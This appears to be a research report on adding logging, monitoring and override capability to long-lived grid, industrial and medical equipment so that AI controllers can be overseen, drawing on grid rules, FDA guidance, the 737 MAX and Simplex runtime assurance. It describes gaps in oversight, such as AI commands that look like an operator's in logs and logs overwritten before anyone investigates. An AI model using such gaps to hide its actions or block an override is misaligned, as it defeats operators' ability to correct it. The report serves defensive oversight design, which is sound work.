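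Although that last permission is reasonable for catching intruders, it is unhelpful for investigating an AI. A harmful command looks normal to intrusion-detection software if the model sends it from its usual address, in its usual format and at its usual time of day. The utility could lawfully delete the record of that command long before anyone knew it mattered.

NERC sorts grid computer systems into high, medium and low impact by how much harm their loss could cause. The standard covers all high-impact systems. It covers medium-impact systems only if a device outside the security perimeter can reach them over a two-way network connection. It does not cover low-impact systems. FERC counted about 1,636 US entities subject to its grid cybersecurity standards and estimated that 400 of them would have new work to do.

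FERC also thought the standard too narrow. It gave NERC 12 months to extend it to systems outside the perimeter that control electronic and physical access, such as remote login gateways and door-badge servers. Utility trade associations objected that utilities were short of money, equipment and staff, and that extra monitoring would overwhelm analysts with false alarms. They asked for a feasibility study first. FERC refused, noting that two of the three grid cybersecurity incidents in NERC's report for 2024 were attempts to compromise such access systems. The wider version, CIP-015-2, won 87% approval in NERC's industry ballot, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator.

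FERC approved CIP-015-2 on 10 August 2026. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026), the deadlines begin on 1 October 2028 with the internal networks of control centres. Access systems serving those centres follow a year later. Substations, power stations and other medium-impact sites have until October 2030, and their access systems until October 2031. The programme will have taken nearly nine years from FERC's first order, over twice as long as the FAA allowed for its 1997 recorder upgrade. Part of the reason, as with aircraft, is that the sites are scattered and some of the work may need a scheduled outage.

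Dragos sells monitoring systems, so it stands to gain from the rule. It reports that only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed had adequate network monitoring. Its clients are not a random sample, and the firm decides what counts as adequate, but the figure is still some reason to think that many utilities will start with very little monitoring.

### What the grid rule costs

The only official cost estimate covers paperwork. FERC expects each of the 400 entities to spend 340 hours a year for three years documenting its processes, at a total of $11,595,360 a year, or about $29,000 per entity. (FERC's table lists $32,116, which doesn't match the sum of its own rows.) The estimate leaves out taps, switches, monitoring computers, software licences and the analysts who read the alerts, which presumably make up most of the expense. FERC published no figures for equipment. When the trade associations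 warned that deployment would be costly, it answered that they had given no evidence and that it believed the benefits would exceed the costs.

NERC collected some information on costs for its *Internal Network Security Monitoring Feasibility Study Report* (2024). FERC had asked whether monitoring could extend to the systems that CIP-015 leaves out, and NERC surveyed utilities across the industry. It blacked out most of the results in the public version because they could help someone plan an attack. Anyone comparing the costs of early and late installation on the grid therefore lacks public evidence like that from the FAA's dispute over recorder prices.

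The published parts of NERC's study list equipment retrofits and network redesign among the main obstacles, along with a shortage of skilled staff and possible bottlenecks in the supply of managed switches and taps. For sites not yet built, NERC suggests requiring certain network features from the start, including separate zones and "traffic analysis points", where someone can later connect a monitor. Like spare wire in a duct, these features provide for later additions, so the operator can choose and buy the monitoring software after the substation is built.

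NERC also warned that requiring monitoring too early at small sites might discourage owners from modernising. Today's monitoring products work mainly on Ethernet and internet-protocol networks, and CIP-015 leaves serial links out of scope. A utility that replaces old serial equipment with a modern network could therefore bring the site under a monitoring duty it would otherwise avoid. NERC recommended simpler measures first, such as keeping an inventory of equipment and defining where each network ends. FERC (2026) has since approved different controls for low-impact systems, including authenticating remote users and detecting malicious communications, but not full internal monitoring.

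### The German inverters that would all switch off together

Grid monitoring reaches equipment that is already connected to a network, but Germany had to change the behaviour of several hundred thousand machines, most of which had no network connection.

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. In Europe the grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. German connection rules from the mid-2000s required inverters on local low-voltage networks to disconnect at once if the frequency went above 50.2 Hz. This built-in override seemed harmless because Germany had only about 2 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity at the end of 2005, but by the end of 2011 it had about 25 GW.

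On a sunny day, a rise to 50.2 Hz could then have disconnected about 9 GW of solar power within a fraction of a second. The continental European grid holds fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3 GW. The frequency would have dropped sharply, and grid operators might have had to cut off customers to stop it falling further. If the frequency recovered, the inverters could have reconnected at the same time and started the cycle again. Such a rise was rare, but one happened on 4 November 2006, when the European grid split into three parts and the frequency in the north-eastern part went above 51 Hz.

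Each inverter followed the rule, and one inverter switching off is a sound safety measure. The danger arose because so many machines had the same threshold. A fleet of AI controllers with the same override setting could have the same problem, and nobody would find it by testing a single unit.

The problem was easy to correct in new inverters. A revised German rule, compulsory from January 2012, required them to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose above 50.2 Hz, and to disconnect only at 51.5 Hz. In July 2012 the government issued an ordinance covering around 315,000 existing installations, generally those above 10 kilowatts. The largest had to be modified by August 2013 and the smallest by the end of 2014. Technicians visited the sites and changed a setting or updated the software. If an inverter could not reduce its output gradually, they could give it a different cut-off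 frequency from its neighbours, so that the inverters would switch off in stages.

The consultancy Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart had estimated in 2011 that the retrofit would cost between €65 million and €175 million. That is roughly €200 to €560 for each of the 315,000 installations, mostly to change a few numbers in software. Setting the same numbers in the factory would have cost next to nothing. Electricity customers paid for the work, half through network charges and half through the surcharge that funded renewable power, and owners paid nothing directly.

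Although the case is often cited as an argument for acting early, and its cost supports that argument, German rule-makers did act early. They required an override from the start, but fixed its threshold before anyone knew how many machines would share it. The inverters had no cheap way to change the threshold afterwards.

### A communication port in every new generator

The United States had a similar rule. The 2003 edition of IEEE 1547, the engineering standard for connecting small generators to the grid, required them to disconnect within 0.16 seconds if the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 Hz to above 60.5 Hz. The 2018 edition instead requires new generators to stay connected through many disturbances and to have trip thresholds that can be adjusted within set ranges.

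They must also have a communication interface, whether or not anyone plans to use it. The grid operator can use it to read the generator's power output, voltage and operating state, change its settings, including the frequency thresholds, limit its output or tell it to disconnect. The interface must support at least one of three published protocols: IEEE 2030.5, IEEE 1815 (known as DNP3) or SunSpec Modbus. The manufacturer can choose which, so a utility may still have to handle all three. An operator could have made much of the German correction from an office if the generators had had such an interface and a network connected to it.

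IEEE 1547-2018 lets the local grid operator decide whether to connect the port to a network, so thousands of generators may carry a port that nobody uses for years. The provision required very little guesswork, because its designers only had to predict that somebody would want to read a few physical quantities and change a few limits, not which software would eventually supervise the generators.

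Like any forward-fit rule, the standard does not cover generators already on roofs, and it binds manufacturers only where a state or utility has adopted it. It also supports monitoring and override better than logging, because the data available through the port mainly describe what the generator is doing now. A history exists only if someone at the other end of the connection stores the readings.

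### What the December 2025 guidance asks of an old plant

The nine-agency guidance is voluntary, but it is the closest thing to a specification of oversight interfaces for industrial AI. CISA acknowledges contributions from BP and several companies that sell network security products, which may help explain why so much of the guidance concerns networks. The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

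Owners should log the AI's inputs and outputs with times, and give the AI an identity in the logs distinct from any ordinary user or machine. Data should flow out to the AI without giving it a permanent way into the control network. Contracts should state when AI features can be switched off and give the operator control of the switch. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with the change triggered when the AI's performance falls below set thresholds.

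An old plant can meet some of these requests much more easily than others. Suppose the heated tank has a twenty-year-old controller, and its owner adds a model, running on a new server, to adjust the set point.

The new server can log everything the model receives and sends without any change to the plant. Showing that the plant carried out the model's commands is harder. The owner can reconfigure the historian to keep small changes, perhaps after buying more disk space, but a valve without a position sensor will need one. The link to the controller may also be too slow. A serial line at 9,600 bits a second, a common speed on older equipment, carries fewer than a thousand characters a second, and the supervisory system already uses part of that. CISA's worked example of AI for a generator limits data collection to 80% of the network's bandwidth, which an old serial line could reach quickly.

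Whether the AI's commands can be told apart from the operator's depends on how the controller is connected. On an Ethernet network, the model's server has its own address, so a network tap can separate the two, even though the old controller does not check or record who sent each command. An older Modbus serial line allows only one device to issue commands. If that device is the supervisory system, the AI's set points have to pass through it and look the same on the line as the operator's. To distinguish them, either the supervisory software must record the source, or a new gateway must identify the AI before forwarding its command.

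Sending data out is fairly simple where a historian already exists, because the historian can send a copy to another server. Most old controllers send data only when another device requests it, so a plant without a historian needs a new computer to request the data and send it on. A strictly one-way link needs its own hardware and suits only AI that advises, because a model outside the control network cannot send commands back through it. If the model has to command the valve, the owner has to open a return path or put the model inside the control network, where it is harder to isolate.

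Switching the AI off may not require new equipment. If the controller has a little spare memory and the owner tests the change, an engineer can add a few lines to the control program so that it ignores the model's set point whenever the operator selects "AI off". This works because the model runs on a separate server. If the AI is built into a device, the operator can disable it only if the manufacturer provided a way to do so. A stop switch downstream of the controller would need new wiring.

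The old plant's main strength is that it can go back to running without AI, as it did for twenty years. Its original control program can serve as the fallback, although whether that program can take over smoothly in the middle of a batch is a separate design question. A new plant built around AI might have no earlier program to return to. The old plant keeps this advantage only if its owner maintains the staff's skills and the hardware. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the ability to run equipment by hand, and manufacturers eventually stop supplying spare parts for old controllers, as Siemens will for the S7-300.

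## Medical devices: logs, clocks and equipment older than the rules

An intensive-care bed often has a patient monitor, a ventilator and several infusion pumps, made by different companies. The setup resembles the heated tank's control loop, with the monitor as the sensor, the pumps as the valves and a nurse as the controller. Unlike the tank's old controller, most of these machines keep a usable log. But each log covers only one machine, usually in its manufacturer's own format, so anyone who wants to know what happened to the patient has to combine several logs.

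### What pumps, ventilators and monitors record

A "smart" infusion pump delivers a drug at a set rate and checks that rate against limits the hospital has loaded. Its log typically records the drug, the dose, when the infusion started, paused or stopped, and any alert a nurse overrode. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors*, a study of 2,044 wireless pumps at a hospital in Riyadh, also used log entries for every infusion staff cancelled and every attempt to set a dose outside the accepted range.

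Hospitals usually reach these records through the manufacturer's software. *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* describes two ways to collect them from the widely used Alaris pumps. Staff can connect each pump to a PC by serial cable, or server software can collect the data while the pumps run. A study of B. Braun pumps, *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms*, could include only hospitals that had signed a data licensing agreement. It also had to discard records from pumps whose serial number had been reset to "0" after a major repair, because records from several such pumps would have appeared to come from one.

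Ni, Lingren and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating and Evaluating the Data Quality and Utility of Smart Pump Information*, tried to match pump records from the newborn intensive-care unit at Cincinnati Children's Hospital with doctors' orders. The records were stored in the manufacturer's reporting system and were not linked to the hospital's electronic health record. Of 764,624 pump records from 2014, 71% had both a valid patient number and a drug name, as did 66% of those from 2016. The researchers could not reliably match the rest to any order. Staff typed the patient number into the pump by hand, and they sometimes left out a digit or entered the patient's name instead.

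The team compared 23,397 of the usable pump records, and 10,575 entries that staff had made in the health record, with the doses that doctors had ordered. About 3% of each set disagreed with the orders, but mostly on different occasions. The pump records included 126 doses more than double the ordered amount, compared with 41 in the staff's entries. Some of these mismatches were probably late paperwork, because the team counted any order entered more than 30 minutes after the dose as a mismatch. Even so, an AI that relied on the health record alone would sometimes be wrong about what the patient was receiving.

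A ventilator produces more data than a hospital can easily transmit. *Tele-monitoring system for intensive care ventilators in isolation rooms*, a project at Asan Medical Center in Seoul, used a protocol from the manufacturer, Maquet, that offered 180 channels of waveforms, breath measurements, settings and alarms. Because data traffic was limited, the engineers took only 79, and asked respiratory staff which ones mattered. At a large German university hospital, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, some ventilator settings enter the patient's record automatically while staff enter others by hand. Connections can also fail unnoticed at the time. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* excluded ventilator alarms from its analysis because transmission errors had prevented them from being recorded correctly in the monitors' log.

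The patient monitor's log is often the easiest to read. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* (Sowan, Reed and Staggers, 2016) describes the log that Philips monitors kept at a hospital system in San Antonio. It listed each alarm with the measured value and the limit it had crossed, and recorded 21 kinds of staff action, such as silencing an alarm or changing a limit. Clinicians, hospital engineers, researchers and the manufacturer's representatives could export it to a spreadsheet in minutes, at no cost. The log showed that the low-oxygen alarm was set at 90% for one patient and at 50%, which is dangerously low, for another.

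The central station overwrote entries in this log after 90 days, so a hospital that began to suspect a problem after four months would find no entries from the first month. Sowan and colleagues' printed sample has columns for the time, the bed, the patient, the event and the central station's computer, but none for the person who acted, so if an AI silenced alarms through the same station, its entries might look just like a nurse's.

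### Clocks that disagree

Several logs can be combined reliably only if their clocks agree. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* (Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by the anaesthetist Julian Goldman that examined more than 1,700 clocks and 1,300 medical devices at four hospitals. Only 3% of the devices showed the correct time, and 20% were wrong by half an hour or more, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. One ultrasound machine was more than 42 years behind, probably because its clock had reset to 1970, the year from which many computers count time.

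Goldman's study is well over a decade old, and hospitals that have since networked their devices may do better. But unsynchronised clocks drift apart. Goodwin and colleagues report that one research team measured a drift of 140 parts per million between a video camera and a medical records server. That is half a second an hour, or about six minutes a month. At that rate, two clocks set to the same time would differ by more than half an hour within six months.

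Errors of this size can reverse the recorded order of events. Suppose a patient is receiving an opioid, a painkiller that can slow breathing. The monitor's clock is right, but the pump's is seven minutes fast.

| Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Pump raises the opioid dose | 14:02 | 14:09 |
| Monitor sounds a slow-breathing alarm | 14:06 | 14:06 |

The alarm sounded four minutes after the dose was raised. The gap in the logs is the true gap plus the monitor's clock error minus the pump's, or 4 + 0 − 7 = −3 minutes. An investigator who merges the two logs would conclude that someone raised the dose three minutes after the patient's breathing had slowed, when the higher dose came first and may have caused the alarm. If a learned model had set the dose, its developers might spend weeks looking for the reason it did not respond to the alarm, although the alarm had not yet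 sounded when the model raised the dose.

If an investigator knows only that two devices' clocks are each within five minutes of the true time, the order of events recorded on different devices is certain only when their logged times differ by more than ten minutes. A technician can often correct the logged times by comparing both clocks with a reliable one soon after the event and subtracting the errors, provided nobody has reset the clocks in the meantime.

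Even when the clocks are correct, smaller delays remain. On one monitor that Goodwin and colleagues cite, the blood pressure trace appeared 0.9 seconds late and the pulse trace 1.4 seconds late. These delays matter little to a nurse, but they could matter to a model that looks for patterns between the two signals.

Clock error is among the easiest of these problems to prevent. A device with a network connection and suitable software can fetch the time from a central server, as phones do. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.17 2022a* (2022), part of the standard for medical images, advises keeping ordinary equipment synchronised to within about half a second. If an older device lacks that software, someone has to set its clock by hand.

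### Standards for sharing data and accepting commands

Goldman also led work on a more ambitious remedy, the Integrated Clinical Environment (ICE), which the standards body ASTM published in 2009 as F2761. The standard describes how devices from different manufacturers could work together around one patient. A common example involves a pump that gives a dose of opioid when the patient presses a button. The pump cannot detect that the patient's breathing has slowed, and the monitor that detects this has no way to stop the pump.

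In an ICE system, both devices connect through a *network controller* to a *supervisor*, a computer that runs a safety program. When the monitor reports low oxygen and slow breathing, the supervisor sends the pump a stop command. A *data logger* records the commands and data passing between the devices, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident as they would from an aircraft's flight recorder. ICE combines monitoring, logging and override, and it could be designed without knowing what program the supervisor would run. But it works only with pumps that accept a stop command from outside. ICE has appeared mostly in research prototypes, such as the open-source OpenICE, and its logger is far from standard equipment on hospital wards.

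Engineers had made an earlier attempt in the 1990s with the Medical Information Bus, a standard connection meant to replace each manufacturer's own. It also struggled, going through several versions without commercial success, according to a paper from HL7 & IHE (2023), two organisations that write standards for health data. *Information Technology in Critical Care*, a review from 2015, cites a survey in which more than 90% of hospitals used at least six types of medical device, but only about a third connected them to one another or to their health records. Most devices had some kind of output port but no common language for exchanging data.

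The current candidate for that language is IEEE 11073 service-oriented device connectivity (SDC). A device that uses SDC announces itself on the network and describes what it measures, which alarms it can raise and which settings other devices can change. They can then subscribe to its data or request a change. The manufacturer chooses which settings to open, so a ventilator might report everything and accept no commands. ISO/IEEE (2024) sets base requirements for devices and software in such a system.

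Hospitals have been slow to adopt SDC. IHE has written a detailed profile that tells manufacturers how to implement it. The latest version, IHE (2026), is still a standard for trial use, and a separate paper, IHE (2025), sets out plans for joint testing and then product certification. Ascom, which makes hospital communication systems, already promotes SDC for alarm handling. Slides from April 2025 published by Snitem (2025), the French device manufacturers' association, describe today's hospital connections as proprietary, one-way and incomplete, and present SDC as the connection of the future. Manufacturers do not have to use it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognised 12 earlier IEEE 11073 standards in 2013, but as Today's Medical Developments reported, recognition only helps manufacturers that choose to declare conformity.

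### Section 524B and the devices sold before it

US law sets some requirements for connected medical devices, but they address security rather than the oversight of automation. Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. It covers *cyber devices*, which the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines as devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. FDA reads the second condition broadly, so a USB or serial port meets it even if the manufacturer never intended the device to go online.

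A manufacturer that asks FDA to authorise such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must have processes that keep the device reasonably secure. It must issue patches on a regular cycle for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones. It must also list the device's software components, including those from other suppliers. The statute doesn't mention logs, but it lets FDA add further security requirements by regulation, so the agency could probably make security logging compulsory without a new law.

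For now, FDA recommends logging in medical devices. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance issued on 3 February, advises manufacturers to design devices that detect and record security events, with a secure way to store the log files off the device. Manufacturers should document where the files are, what format they use and how analysis software can read them. Authorised users should be able to obtain a machine-readable record of software changes, which anyone investigating an AI would want. FDA also tells designers to expect future patches, which will probably need extra storage and processing capacity, so it is in effect asking them to build in spare capacity.

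The guidance is not binding. Its examples of events to record are configuration changes, login attempts and unusual network traffic. As under the power grid's monitoring rule, the record may leave out ordinary commands, such as a dose change from an authorised AI.

Section 524B took effect on 29 March 2023 and does not apply to submissions that FDA received before then. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, an older device comes under the law only when its manufacturer makes a change that needs FDA's review before sale. A pump that FDA cleared in 2015 can stay in use under the old rules until its manufacturer makes such a change. Congress also left FDA's general powers over device safety intact, including for devices authorised earlier, so the agency could still act against an old device it considered dangerous.

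Lawyers at Morgan Lewis (2025) pointed out that FDA's 2025 guidance did not cover how devices that can no longer take updates could meet the new requirements. The 2026 version advises manufacturers to tell customers, such as hospitals, when support will end, and to have a process ready for transferring the risk to them if the device stays in service.

### Why a small change can be a large project

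FDA authorises most moderate-risk devices through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. In both cases FDA authorises a particular design. A manufacturer that alters a cleared device has to assess the risks, test the change and keep records of both. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) before it can sell the altered version. Morgan Lewis notes that manufacturers must also report some updates to FDA as corrections.

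A manufacturer might want to add a network port to a 15-year-old pump so that hospitals can log its commands. FDA's guidance cites new connectivity as an example of a change that may affect cybersecurity. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a manufacturer that makes such a change to a cyber device must submit all the documentation that a new device would need. The pump's manufacturer would have to analyse threats the original designers never considered and hire specialists to try to break into the pump. It would also need the original development tools and test programs, which FDA advises companies to keep but which may have been lost years ago.

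By contrast, FDA lists a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone among those unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and asks for much less security documentation. A manufacturer could therefore face less security paperwork for altering how a device makes decisions than for adding a port through which a hospital could check them. (The new algorithm might still need clinical evidence.)

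The FDA's fee for a standard 510(k) was about $26,000 in fiscal year 2026. That is 52 cents per pump across 50,000 pumps, but $52 per pump across the last 500 of an old model. Engineering and testing presumably cost far more, and most of that expense also doesn't depend on how many pumps remain. The NTSB's figure of $250,000 for designing an aircraft recorder kit is a similar fixed cost, although public estimates of the cost per device are much harder to find in medicine than in aviation.

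A delay in clearance can cost a manufacturer more than the filing itself. In early 2020 Becton Dickinson halted most shipments of its Alaris pumps because changes it had made since the last clearance required a new one. FDA cleared the updated system in July 2023, more than three years later.

Hospitals can't easily avoid the problem by doing the work themselves. If a hospital significantly changes a device's performance, safety specifications or intended use, FDA may treat the hospital as a remanufacturer, with many of a manufacturer's duties. Reading data from an existing port is usually much simpler because it doesn't change the device.

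### When nobody can update the device

The available figures on old devices in hospitals are indirect. The FBI's 2022 notice cited an industry finding that more than 40% of medical devices at the end-of-life stage get few or no security patches. *Critical Medical Devices Unable to Support PQC Transition* (Coker, 2026) reports a finding by the security company Forescout that only 6% of connected medical devices, and 16% of operational technology in healthcare, could support post-quantum cryptography. This is a new kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A device can fail this demanding test and still keep an excellent log, so Forescout's figures are better evidence of how few devices can take on new security functions than of how many are obsolete. Forescout sells products that protect such equipment.

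Few hospitals can afford to replace every device that has lost support. Zorz (2026) interviewed Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven for *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, a title that fairly summarizes the usual advice. A hospital can move the device to a separate part of its network, let it communicate only with the few computers it needs, close unused ports and watch its traffic for unusual activity. If the risk remains too high, staff can disconnect the device and write down its readings by hand, but they lose the data feed.

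The same approach can supply a log. *Vital Recorder*, a free research program, collects data from a patient monitor, an anaesthesia machine, infusion pumps and other devices on a single time base. An hour of data from six devices, with nine detailed waveforms and 90 sets of numbers, takes up less than 10 megabytes. A bed in constant use would therefore produce less than 90 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. An external recorder also avoids the problem of a pump whose clock is wrong. But, like the taps on a plant's network, it captures only the data a device sends out, and only in formats the program can decode.

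### Approving changes to AI in advance

FDA's expectations for monitoring AI after sale are less settled than its security guidance. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device, including checks on its performance in use. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the agency still planned to finalise the draft, and FDA had put it on the B-list of its guidance agenda, behind documents it considered more urgent. According to the law firm Fenwick, FDA has also asked the public how to measure such devices' performance in practice and what makes this difficult.

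FDA has gone further on updates. A learned model may improve with new data every few months, and a new submission each time would be slow, so a manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original submission. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and what effect it expects. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that this applies even to the riskiest devices, as long as the change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in August 2025.

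Suppose a monitor contains a model that predicts dangerous drops in blood pressure. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model once a year on data from more hospitals, and to release the new version only if it catches at least 90% of the drops in a fixed set of test cases. Letting the model adjust a drug pump would almost certainly fall outside the plan, because it would change the device's purpose. Manufacturers must make the changes exactly as planned, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses, so they have to know in some detail what they will want to change.

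Such a plan is therefore of limited use for a device that may receive AI later. A pump manufacturer with no model in development has nothing to describe in the plan, and can't get approval for an AI that another company may build in 2035. But it can include a documented data port in the original submission, when its engineers have to do the security analysis and testing for the whole pump anyway.

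## Override and fallback: taking control back from automation

A data port lets a hospital see what a pump is doing, but the hospital needs an override to stop a harmful command. An override is harder to add later than a data port because it has to act on a running machine and then transfer control to something else.

### The parts of an override

An override needs a detector, an authority, a switch and a fallback controller. The detector identifies the problem. On the heated tank, it could be a device that compares the temperature with a limit, or an operator looking at a display. The authority is the person or device entitled to act on what the detector finds. In an aircraft this is usually the pilot, while in a plant it is often a device that trips without human approval. The switch disconnects the automation's command from the actuator, and it must sit where the AI cannot block it, such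 as on the wire to the steam valve. The fallback controller must then keep the platform safe, starting from whatever state the AI left it in, which may be far outside its normal working range.

Chemical plants have long had automatic overrides called safety instrumented systems. Each has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valve, and under the international standard IEC 61511, engineers should keep it separate from the ordinary controls. A plant with such a system already has part of an override for an AI, as long as nobody connects the AI to the safety system as well.

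When a person holds the authority to override, a switch alone is not enough. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that an overseer needs the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do it. If overseers lack either, an organisation can hold them responsible for harm they had no real power to prevent.

### The time available

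An override works only if it meets this condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time the hazard takes to develop

The time needed to take back control runs from the start of the fault, possibly well before anyone could know about it, until the platform is out of danger, which may be well after someone has pressed the override button.

Suppose the AI controlling the heated tank opens the steam valve fully and leaves it open. The tank starts at 80 °C and warms by half a degree a minute. The batch is ruined at 95 °C, so the hazard takes 30 minutes to develop. An alarm sounds at 85 °C. The operator needs five minutes to find the cause and four to walk to a hand valve and close it, and the steam already in the pipes keeps heating the tank for another two minutes.

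| Stage | Alarm at 85 °C | Alarm at 92 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 10 min | 24 min |
| Decide | 5 min | 5 min |
| Act, including leftover heat | 6 min | 6 min |
| Total | 21 min | 35 min |
| Time until the batch is ruined | 30 min | 30 min |

The same operator using the same valve has nine minutes to spare with the lower alarm but is five minutes too late with the higher one.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot over Arizona passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, knew the remedy and radioed "two recover" three times ("two" was the student), but could not move the student's controls. An automatic system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it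 out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Suppose the instructor could have flown the student's aircraft by remote control, but began the recovery three seconds later than the automatic system did. At 900 feet a second, the aircraft would have lost another 2,700 feet, about all the height it had left. Only an automatic monitor can react fast enough to a hazard like this.

### How quickly people take over

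Much of the experimental evidence on human takeover comes from driving simulators. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency. The median driver took about four and a half seconds, or about six after reading during the drive, and the slowest took nearly 26 seconds. These times are probably longer than people would need in an emergency, but they vary so widely that designers have to allow for people who take much longer than the median.

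People can take back control quickly and still make poor decisions. For *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues warned distracted drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers who got the shorter warning reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. A warning therefore has to leave enough time to understand the situation as well as to reach the controls.

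Pilots train for emergencies much more than drivers do, but the training may help less than their test results suggest. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, 2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots handled problems such as a stall well when these occurred as they had in practice, but responded more slowly and less consistently when the problems came as a surprise. An AI that fails once in several years will nearly always take its operators by surprise.

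### The cutoff switches on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a physical cutoff for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. It contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

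Two switches between the pilots' seats cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. The accident crew never used them. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so neither crew knew it existed, and the accident crew had to work out what was happening amid several other warnings.

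The Ethiopian pilots knew more, because Boeing had issued a bulletin after the first crash. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report of April 2019, the pilots used the cutoff soon after MCAS first pushed the nose down. But the switches also disabled the electric trim buttons on the pilots' control columns, leaving only a hand-turned wheel. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabiliser prevented the first officer from moving it with the wheel. The flight recorder shows electric trim working again about two and a half minutes later, so someone had presumably turned the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The crew had also left the engines at take-off power, and the NTSB later argued that the final Ethiopian report gave too little weight to the crew's part in the accident.

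On the previous 737 model, one of the two switches disconnected only the automatic commands and left the pilots' electric trim working. On the MAX, either switch disconnected the electric trim as well, as the *Seattle Times* reported in 2019. The Ethiopian crew therefore had to choose between a motor that MCAS could also use and no motor. An override for an AI should disconnect the AI and leave the operator's powered controls working.

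Boeing had also misjudged how long pilots would need to decide. A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA required MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time it was triggered, and never to push harder than the pilots could counter with the control column. These changes greatly reduced what the crew had to detect and gave them much more time to detect it.

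### Simplex: checking each command before it takes effect

Engineers can also put the check between the automation and the actuators. In *runtime assurance*, a small trusted mechanism examines each command from a controller that nobody has fully verified, and replaces the command if it would be unsafe. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components: a high-performance controller, which may be a learned model; a fallback controller that guarantees safety, perhaps with worse performance; and a decision module that switches between them.

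The decision module has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system safe from there indefinitely. Some states are unrecoverable even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer brake in time.

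For the car, the boundary is easy to calculate. If the brakes can slow it by *a* metres per second every second, a car at speed *v* needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. With *d* metres left before the wall, its state is recoverable only while

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

Suppose an AI is driving at 20 metres a second, the brakes manage 8 metres per second squared, and the decision module checks ten times a second. The car needs 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. At 28.5 metres from the wall, the AI asks to hold its speed. By the next check the car would be at 26.5 metres, which is still enough, so the module lets the command through. At 26.5 metres the AI asks again. This time the car would end up at 24.5 metres, too close to stop, so the module blocks the command and applies the brakes. The car stops 1.5 metres from the wall. (A real system would keep a larger margin for wet roads and sensor errors.)

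No such simple formula exists for an aircraft flying over mountains. Instead, the decision module can repeatedly simulate the fallback's manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position and switch to the fallback when the simulated path comes too close to the ground.

Neither calculation depends on how the AI works. The module needs the platform's position, speed and braking or climbing ability, and uses the AI's command only to work out where the platform would go next. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change the main controller. An owner could in principle install the decision module, switch and fallback before choosing an AI, and keep them through several changes of supplier. For a platform that will outlast its software, this is probably the strongest technical argument for building the override early.

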